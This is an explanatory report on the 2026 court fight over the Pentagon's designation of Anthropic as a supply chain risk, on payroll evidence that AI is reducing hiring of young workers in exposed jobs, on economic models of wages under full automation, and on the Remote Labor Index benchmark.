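The second law refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person". In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three D.C. Circuit appeals judges read this as covering a company that openly limits how customers may use its product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, with or without bad intent. They focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On free speech, they held that the Pentagon acted because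 Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of its opinions, as the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) puts it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. Her objection is persuasive, because sabotage works only if the victim does not know about it. The Pentagon had known about Anthropic's two limits from the start and had given the company a top-secret clearance while they were in force. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

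Because the laws differ, the two rulings' definitions of a supply chain risk could both stand. The rulings conflict more directly over why the government acted. For now, the second designation keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain, although Lin's ruling removed the wider ban on doing business with defence contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

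### Should a company be able to refuse?

Neither ruling decides who should set limits on military AI. The government's best argument is that elected officials should set them, because voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but neither can replace the chief executive of a private company. Fox News quoted the acting attorney general as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company".

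Another, more practical argument is that uncertainty arises when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles has no time to make that call. Although Anthropic could not switch Claude off, it could accuse the Pentagon of breaking the contract or refuse to supply the next model. An army that had built its plans around Claude would have reason to worry about either.

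Anthropic's best argument is that it was refusing to sell a product for a use it considered unsafe. A company that trains and tests a model may know better than a customer how it can fail, just as an aircraft manufacturer may know which manoeuvres would break a wing. The Pentagon could buy another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

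These arguments are compatible as long as there are other suppliers. The government can set its policy and buy from a company that accepts it, while Anthropic keeps its limits and loses the contract. The designation went further by penalizing Anthropic for refusing. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that other American companies could face the same punishment, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company that expects to be blacklisted may never tell the military that its product is unsafe for some purpose.

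The government's case would be stronger if Claude were irreplaceable, or if every leading AI company imposed the same limits, because a refusal would then amount to a veto over policy. But the easier a supplier is to replace, the less its refusal protects anyone, which is the race argument applied to suppliers instead of armies. OpenAI's deal, hours after the ban, suggests that one company's limits will rarely stop a determined government from using AI as it likes.

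### Whom each rule binds

The three kinds of rule differ in reach and in how easily someone can undo them.

| Rule | Whom it binds | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **A binding CCW protocol** | States that join it | A state withdraws with a year's notice, but stays bound until the end of any war it is then fighting |
| **Directive 3000.09** | The American military | The Pentagon rewrites it, or waives the review for an urgent need |
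| **Anthropic's contract terms** | Customers who use Claude | The customer changes supplier, or the company gives way |

Of these measures, only a treaty could bind Russia, and Russia can refuse to join. The delay before a country can withdraw is valuable because governments are most tempted to drop a limit in the middle of a war. The delay would not stop a government from breaking the limit, but it would make a violation harder to excuse.

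The directive already applies to one of the world's most powerful armed forces, and it requires tests that a short treaty might leave out, but the people it restrains can change it. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's contract alone, but Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation. A contract with an AI company also does not restrain someone who can build a weapon from ordinary parts, as Russia reportedly did for the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

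Congress could write into law either the directive's review or a requirement that humans approve certain attacks. A defense secretary could not then waive that rule without Congress's permission, and "all lawful uses" would no longer include whatever the law forbade. This would address the government's objection that a private company should not make military policy, but not the objection that America's enemies might automate anyway.

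## The payroll study of young workers in jobs exposed to AI

If AI were starting to cause mass unemployment, employers' monthly payroll records should show it early. The best-known study of such records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). The newest version, with data up to June 2026, reports no widespread loss of jobs, but it does report a large and growing gap in employment between young workers in jobs that AI could do much of and young workers in other jobs.

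### Payroll records and the measure of exposure

The data come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. The economists followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021, so that workers at new ADP clients would not be counted as new hires. The set includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, with their ages, base pay and job titles. About 30 percent of the titles were missing, and the economists filled in some of them from the same worker's other records.

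They then needed each occupation's exposure, an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Their main measure comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who split occupations into tasks and rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts in full if the model could do this alone, and as half if it would need extra software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and four count in full and two count as half, its exposure is (4 + 0.5 × 2) / 10, or 50 percent.

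The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. Health aides are in the least exposed group, while accountants, receptionists and software developers are in the most exposed. Chief executives are also in the most exposed group, though companies are unlikely to replace them first. The measure estimates whether AI could speed up the work, not whether an employer would then want fewer workers. If a bookkeeper works twice as fast, the employer might cut a colleague's job, or might keep the same staff and have better books.

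A second measure comes closer to showing whether AI replaces workers. Anthropic classifies real conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task, such as formatting a document, or works on it with the model.

### The 19 percent gap

Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew more slowly in the most exposed group, by 4 percent.

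Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed groups had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start. They had 89, which is 19 percent fewer than 110. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the other groups, so the figure does not mean that 19 percent of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. A year earlier, the same calculation gave 15 percent.

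Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. This is some evidence against a slump in demand for accounting or software, which should have hurt experienced workers too. It does not rule one out, because firms that expect hard times often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and young people depend most on new hiring.

The Claude usage data fit the idea that AI is replacing some beginners. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand over whole tasks, and this relationship was weaker for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at textbook knowledge, which new graduates have, than at knowledge gained through practice. If so, a version of the race argument applies to employers. Every firm will need experienced accountants in ten years, but each can save money now by leaving its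 competitors to train them.

### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

A gap between two kinds of job can appear even if no employer changes the mix of people it hires. Suppose a software company has borrowed too much and cuts a fifth of its young staff, while a supermarket chain expands by a tenth. The invented numbers below show how many young workers each employs before and after these changes.

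| | Exposed jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **Software company** | 100 → 80 | 10 → 8 |
| **Supermarket chain** | 10 → 11 | 100 → 110 |
| **Both firms together** | 110 → 91 | 110 → 118 |

Across the firms combined, exposed jobs fell 17 percent and other jobs grew 7 percent, a shortfall of 23 percent by the method above. Yet within each firm, both kinds of job changed by the same percentage, and AI caused none of these changes. If the software company had instead cut its exposed jobs to 60 and its other jobs to 8, a comparison within the firm would show a shortfall of 25 percent, because 60 is 25 percent less than 80.

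The economists made this comparison for real firms, separately for each age group. Young workers' employment fell about 7 percent in the most exposed jobs and about 11 percent in the second most exposed group, relative to the least exposed jobs in the same firm. Older workers showed little or no such decline. The declines for young workers are smaller than the 19 percent gap, which suggests that part of that gap reflects which firms grew. However, comparisons within firms can miss some effects of AI, for example in a call centre where everyone does exposed work and there are no other jobs for comparison.

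The results within firms also depend on how the economists prepare the data. Earlier versions of the study led with estimates of this kind, first 13 percent and later 16 percent. The economists have since improved how they match job titles to occupations. With the original, stricter selection of firms, the new data show a decline of only about 5 percent for the most exposed group, which could be due to chance, and 12 percent for the next group. The economists now lead with the 19 percent figure, which needs no statistical model but rules out fewer other explanations.

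### Rival explanations

The economists also tested whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table shows how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed group lagged behind growth in the least exposed group.

| Difference the economists adjusted for | Remaining gap, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18 points |
| **Sensitivity to interest rates** | 18 points |
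| **Remote work** | 15 points |
| **Share of college graduates** | 9 points |
| **All three** | 8 points (could be chance) |

Higher interest rates might explain the gap, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. But higher rates hit trades such as construction hardest, and those have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity to rates relies on data from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss software companies that depended on cheap loans. The timing is better evidence against this explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

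*Over-hiring after the pandemic.* Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed. That lead had disappeared by November 2022. If the decline were only a correction for over-hiring, it would have ended there, but the most exposed jobs then fell 17 points behind. The decline also extends beyond technology. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the gap, and excluding technology firms shrinks it from 19 to 17 points in the sample that starts in 2021.

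A tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped American firms from deducting the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money. This made programmers more expensive to employ, but it can hardly explain the gap, which remains when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, but the gap still widened over the following year.

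The most exposed jobs were already declining relative to others in 2021 and 2022, before most employers had heard of ChatGPT. The economists' figures rule out a simple return to normal as the explanation, but not a longer decline that had some other cause and might have continued without AI.

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, cutting the gap in half. Young workers' employment in jobs that need a degree may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is the better estimate. But AI may affect these jobs because it is good at what colleges teach. If so, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Exposed jobs that rarely require a degree have also lost young workers, so education cannot be the whole explanation.

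The ADP sample may exaggerate the gap between the most and least exposed jobs. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large national survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and government, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. Young people may also have found work at small firms, which ADP's data mostly leave out.

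*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a separate Census Bureau paper, supports the broad finding. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13 percent lower, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. That shift may explain why the payroll study found little change in base pay. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead earns less, but programmers' salaries stay the same.

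This evidence makes it likely that AI has reduced the hiring of beginners. The size of the effect is much less certain, but the 5 to 12 percent found within firms is a safer estimate than 19 percent.

### Studies that found little effect

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing across the whole economy. If bookkeepers fell from 2 percent of workers to 1 percent and nurses rose by the same amount, the mix would have shifted by one percentage point. The Lab's first edition found broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, its co-authors wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The 2026 update, with data through March, found no statistically significant fall in employment in the sectors most exposed to AI, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*. The mix is changing about as fast as it did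 in the computer and internet eras, though it changed slightly faster in the early months (Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*).

This is consistent with the payroll study, which also found no widespread loss of jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of ADP's sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022, so young workers in those groups account for less than 6 percent of the sample. A 19 percent shortfall among them amounts to about one job in a hundred, which is easy to miss in data for the whole economy.

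Danish evidence is harder to reconcile with the payroll study. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent after two years. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the latest version, again found no effect on earnings or hours, for individual workers or whole workplaces. Yet most employers in exposed occupations had encouraged or introduced chatbots, and many workers had new tasks related to AI.

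A workplace might hire fewer beginners and still fall within that 2 percent. If young people in exposed jobs work a tenth of a workplace's hours and their number falls by 19 percent, total hours fall by only 1.9 percent. But the earlier version also found no effect in early-career jobs specifically, so this arithmetic does not settle why the Danish and American results differ. Danish firms may have responded differently from American ones, or something besides AI may have caused much of the American gap. Both versions also concern chatbots, which help with tasks, and AI agents that finish whole tasks could affect hiring more.

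### The American labour market in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs from October, although economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Revisions also took 78,000 jobs off the totals for September and October.

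One month's job figure is weak evidence, because the monthly change during 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 to a gain of 214,000 (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The industries that lost jobs in November don't suggest that AI was the cause either, because waiters and warehouse workers are among the people a language model is least able to replace. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

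AI investment is meanwhile creating jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few of them suit people laid off from work such as graphic design.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million. The count could be too high or too low.

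The count can be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may lay off 500 of them and tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, which adds 500 to the count although AI replaced nobody. If another company finds that AI can do the work of 500 people and waits for that many to leave without replacing them, none of those 500 jobs are counted.

Critics call the first company's behaviour "AI washing". Blaming AI is more flattering than admitting bad planning, and a company may believe the explanation before the software has done any of the work. American technology firms announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and cited AI for nearly half, and Particle.news reports that some analysts see automation as a catch-all excuse. A company may also dismiss people to pay for AI, in which case AI causes the layoffs without making the workers unnecessary.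 Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoffs, said in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was taking over the work.

The second company's behaviour is the bigger problem for anyone using the layoff count to watch for mass unemployment, because the payroll study found that young people's prospects worsened mainly because companies hired less. Using its own model, which is meant to include such effects, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. That is about twice the average in the layoff count, but still small for the country as a whole.

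The number of job cuts that companies attribute to AI also varies widely. Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 planned cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, a record, and only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less able to do office work over the summer, so either a few large companies accounted for most of the May figure or employers changed the reasons they gave.

### How hiring can fall while unemployment stays low

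A company with 100 employees might normally lose 20 people a year and hire 20 replacements. If the job market weakens, more people stay in their jobs, and perhaps only 12 leave. If AI also lets the company manage with two fewer people, it hires ten. It has dismissed nobody and still employs 98 people, but it has offered half as many openings to newcomers.

In the ADP data, both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022, across ages and levels of exposure to AI. Economists call this a "low hire, low fire" labour market. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. The employment gap between these jobs opened because hiring fell further in the most exposed ones.

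The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they have no work and are looking for it, so it leaves out many of the people who would have taken the missing jobs. Suppose 1,000 graduates fail to get the jobs they trained for. If 600 take other jobs, 250 return to college or stop looking, and 150 keep searching, only the 150 count as unemployed.

The unemployment rate can also fall because people stop looking for work. In November it dropped by a tenth of a point while the labour force, which includes everyone working or looking for work, shrank by about 178,000. The labour force had shrunk by a million over the year. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink it, so this does not show that AI discouraged people from looking. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who thought the November report "awesomely strong" because employers were running out of people to hire.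 But wages had risen only 3 percent over the year, less than prices, which would be unlikely in a serious shortage of workers.

### Early signs of mass unemployment

About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). About ten million more would have to be unemployed for the unemployment rate to reach 10 percent, its peak after the 2008 financial crisis. All the layoffs Goldman counted over three and a half years equal 2 percent of that increase. Other figures would probably give an earlier warning than the unemployment rate.

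| Figure | In 2026 | Sign of mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Departures from exposed jobs** | Lower than in 2022 | A rise in layoffs while the economy is growing |
| **Experienced workers in exposed jobs** | No gap like that of the young | A gap that spreads to older workers |
| **Jobs with little exposure** | More young workers than in 2022 | Too few openings for people who lose exposed jobs |
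| **Share of adults in work** | 59.3 percent | A steep fall that ageing cannot explain |
| **Time needed to find a new job** | Longer for some older workers | Longer for most workers, even as output grows |

Growth in less exposed jobs matters most, because mass unemployment happens only if people who lose one job cannot find another. Employment of young workers has fallen in exposed occupations but risen in others, and their total employment in the ADP sample fell by only about 2 percent. Robots that could stock shelves or care for patients cheaply would threaten those other jobs too.

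Evidence on whether job searches are getting longer is mixed. Early in 2026, the Yale researchers had found no increase for people from highly exposed jobs (reported in Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*). By October, Goldman's economists had found that workers aged 35 and older were taking about five weeks longer to find a job (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). This is worth watching because experienced workers have so far seemed safe in the payroll data.

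Researchers can now follow several of these figures between papers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the payroll results, and the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses claims for unemployment benefits. Claims reveal layoffs quickly, but a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim benefits. The tracker would therefore miss most of the harm the payroll study describes, but would be more useful if employers began to dismiss experienced staff.

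A recession could bring that about. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited until downturns to make layoffs from automation, and his team estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Spread evenly over ten years, that would be less than 1 percent of workers a year, and most might find other jobs. If all of them lost their jobs in one recession and found nothing else, unemployment would rise from 4 to about 13 percent. This would look like any other recession until the recovery, when companies' output would return to its old level but they would not hire people back.

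## Economic models of an economy that no longer needs human labour

Payroll records show where hiring has fallen, but not whether people who lose work to AI will keep finding other jobs. To study that, economists model how firms divide work between people and machines. Wages rise forever in some of these models and collapse within a few years in others, depending mainly on how much work AI can eventually do and how quickly it takes over that work.

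### Why earlier machines did not end work

Most of the models build on one by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats every job as a bundle of tasks. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also makes products cheaper, which increases demand for the tasks people still do. Companies may also invent new tasks for people.

Suppose an accounting firm has 100 staff and 1,000 clients. Software takes over 40 percent of the work, so 60 people could now serve the same clients. But the firm lowers its prices and grows to 1,400 clients, so it needs 84 people. It then adds a tax planning service that employs another 16, bringing its staff back to 100.

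Economies as a whole have mostly followed this pattern for two centuries, though many workers lost out. The balance between work lost to machines and new work for people had begun to shift before modern language models. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) found that American employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades partly because machines displaced people faster, especially in manufacturing, and new tasks did less to make up for it.

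For people to run out of work, AI would have to take over nearly all existing tasks. If software did 90 percent of an accounting firm's work, the firm would need ten times as many clients to keep its staff. AI would also have to take over new tasks as fast as companies invented them. Earlier machines could not do this. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs they moved to.

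An AI with general skills might also take the new jobs that displaced workers move into. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs only recombine old abilities, which such an AI would already have. For example, a "prompt engineer" writes instructions for an AI, reads the results and decides whether to try again, all of which people could do long before the job existed.

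### Acemoglu's 2024 estimate

Acemoglu himself expected AI to do much less than this. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks it would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. About 20 percent of tasks were exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms could profitably use it for 23 percent of these, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average saving of 14.4 percent, productivity would rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 percent, over the decade. American productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, so the gain from AI would equal about four months of normal growth.

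The result depends heavily on the two inputs. Only the first row below is Acemoglu's estimate.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| **4.6%** | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| **20%** | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| **20%** | 50% | 10% |
| **50%** | 50% | 25% |

The formula works only for small changes. In the last row, total costs fall by a quarter, so the same resources would actually produce a third more. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with a wider range of occupations and stronger effects.

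AI progress has made several of his assumptions outdated. His savings estimate came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people with tasks such as writing, but AI agents can now finish whole projects. His 23 percent figure came from a study of image-recognition software, which firms had to adapt to each task. They can now rent one general model for many tasks. Generative AI has also spread quickly, reaching about 53 percent of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though using a chatbot is not the same as automating a task at a profit.

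Acemoglu also left out most of AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls such omissions the paper's biggest problem and argues that greater use of computing in research could by itself double productivity growth. This objection is stronger now, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name can devise new methods for difficult physics calculations.

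### How wages can rise and then fall

Productivity gains do not necessarily reach workers. Korinek and Suh model how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do the tasks below a certain level, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another, just as an airline can't make up for missing pilots by adding seats.

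In one of Korinek and Suh's settings, output is Y = 1 / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L), where m is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of machinery and L is the amount of labour. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour, and the labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The table sets L at 1 and K at 10, except in the last row.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
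|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| **50%** | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| **70%** | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| **80%** | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| **90%** | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| **100%** | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |
| **100%, with K at 100** | 101.0 | 1.0 | 1% |

Wages rise at first because machines supply some tasks in abundance, which makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. After about 70 percent, wages fall because too many workers compete for too few tasks. From about 91 percent, a worker is worth no more than a machine that does the same job, and the formula simplifies to Y = K + L. Further investment then raises output but not the wage. In the last row, output has grown ninefold and the labour share is close to zero.

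In a real economy, companies keep building machinery, which raises wages as long as some tasks still need people. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for their model, wages eventually collapse if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by more than 18 percent a year. They grow fastest when that share shrinks by 9 percent a year.

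| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| **Business as usual** | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Keep rising, as output grows about 2% a year |
| **Baseline AGI** | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| **Aggressive AGI** | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| **Bout of automation** | Shrink quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

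In the last scenario, wages fall even though AI never takes over all work, a possibility Korinek also stresses in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Wages recover once investment has caught up, but this takes nine years, and households with mortgages could struggle to make their payments in the meantime.

These scenarios are not forecasts. Their 5- and 20-year timelines come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. Output in the baseline AGI scenario eventually grows by 18 percent a year, far faster than any large economy has grown for long. Scarce land or minerals would slow growth and leave workers worse off. When Korinek and Suh assumed that such resources earn 10 percent of income, wages peaked after about ten years even under business as usual. But wages could recover after a collapse when they assumed that AI speeds up research, because new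 technology also made workers more productive.

### The limit on wages

Workers in Korinek and Suh's model end up earning what a machine earns. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a more general version of this result by assuming that AI can do any work, given enough computing power.

Suppose an AI needs two hours on a computer chip to do what a bookkeeper does in one hour, and the chip rents for $3 an hour. An employer can get an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $6, so a bookkeeper who asks for $7 an hour will not get the job. In general, if a task takes c units of computing power and each unit costs p, the wage for that task cannot stay above c × p. This limit applies even where employers don't use AI, because they would start using it if the wage rose above the limit.

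Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work that growth can do without, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. If people alone produced energy, the rest of the economy would grow until the shortage of energy held it back. Energy would then become so valuable that it would be worth using AI to produce it, however much computing that took. The same reasoning applies to all bottleneck work, so AI eventually does some of every kind. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

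Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model because each hour of bookkeeping that a person does frees two hours of chip time for other uses. But labour's share of income cannot exceed H / (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power needed to replace every worker, so the share approaches zero as Q grows without limit.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Otherwise, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as before and earn their old wages. This argument does not rule out the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because their workers already depend on machinery before AGI arrives, and AGI makes machinery expensive. A zone without AI would have to pay the higher rent on machinery, which rises from 0.25 to 1 per unit between 70 percent and full automation in the first table of wages. Restrepo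 accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, and a real bookkeeper needs at least an office and electricity, which data centres also use.

Even if workers gained as a group, some could lose badly. Restrepo finds that companies automate gradually when computing power is the main constraint, which gives workers time to move to other work. When AI's abilities are the constraint, the computing power is already available, so a single advance can suddenly cut the pay of everyone with a particular skill.

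In both models, everyone works for whatever wage the market offers, however low, so there is no unemployment. In practice, people would become unemployed if that wage fell below the legal minimum or was too low to make working worthwhile.

### Possible ways around the limit

Some economists reply with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary, because her own time is worth more in court. Likewise, even if an AI were better than people at everything, it might be more valuable to use it for other work and leave tasks such as bookkeeping to people. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin relate this argument to whether people would find it useful to trade with ants.

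The principle gives people reason to expect work, but not good pay. The secretary earns a decent wage because the lawyer cannot copy herself. If anyone could rent a copy of the lawyer for $6 an hour, and it typed as well as the secretary, the secretary might keep the job but would earn no more than $6 an hour.

A shortage of computing power would raise the limit on wages. If chips were so valuable for medical research that they rented for $30 an hour, a bookkeeper could earn up to $60 an hour. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers perform 10²¹ operations per second, compared with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Together, the computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, while the world has about 3.5 billion workers. Matching every worker would take 15 to 22 doublings of computing power, or 15 to 22 years if it doubled annually. The estimate dates from 2023, and an AI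 probably does not need a whole brain's worth of computing to keep books. A shortage could therefore protect wages for years, but not indefinitely if chip production kept growing.

Restrepo thinks companies may never automate much of today's work, because computing power will have more important uses. In his model, those jobs survive because they pay too little to be worth replacing. Fortune (2026) nevertheless presented this as a kind of good news, saying that most jobs are not important enough to replace.

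Physical work needs robots as well as computing power, and building another robot costs more than copying software. This would slow automation, though perhaps not for long. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a test with simulated robots, up from 27.6 percent for its predecessor. Real robots, unlike simulated ones, wear out and can injure patients. Until they become good and cheap, carers and plumbers may keep their jobs, but their wages could still fall if millions of former office workers retrained for the same work.

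The best hope for wages may be work that customers want a person to do. Restrepo doubts that there is much of it. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI knew them perfectly, never tired and was always available. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so where the person is part of what customers are buying. For example, people still watch grandmasters play chess, even though programs have been able to beat all of them for years.

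If no amount of computing can replace a person in such work, the limit does not apply to it, and wages could grow with the economy. Suppose people spend 10 percent of their income on services that only a human can provide. With a world income of $100 trillion and 4 billion workers, workers would earn an average of $2,500 a year. If AI made the world ten times richer, they would earn an average of $25,000, and the labour share would stay at 10 percent.

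Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps for people, such as that of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing, but they warn that the jobs might disappear, because people may not tolerate biased human judges if AI is clearly fairer and because robots may become hard to tell from humans. A law requiring a person to answer for each decision might not preserve many jobs either. Someone who spent 20 seconds on each approval, as an Israeli officer described doing with Lavender's targets, could approve 1,440 in an eight-hour day.

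A government could also slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages grow steadily instead of collapsing if limits on automation begin in year 14. The limits reduce output only slightly at first, but the economy eventually gives up almost everything it could have produced without them.

### The Remote Labor Index

These arguments matter only if AI can do most human work. The Remote Labor Index measures how much computer-based freelance work it can do. Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 240 finished projects, including product animations, floor plans and video games. The average project had taken a professional 29 hours and cost $633, though the median price was $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people then judge, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good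 as the freelancer's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 percent. These were mostly cheap projects, together worth 1.2 percent of the total value. Agents often handed in unusable files or incomplete work, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 the best score was about 16 percent, according to Import AI (2026). In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in Anthropic's comparison, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent.

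Some of this progress came from better test conditions. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later set-up that gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize their drafts. Still, Anthropic lists the previous Fable model at 17.9 percent, so much of the latest jump probably comes from the model itself.

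The index leaves out physical work, projects whose results take time to appear, and work that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team. It also leaves out some programming, at which AI is unusually good, so it could understate AI's abilities as well as overstate them. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored very high, it would change professions more than replace them, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

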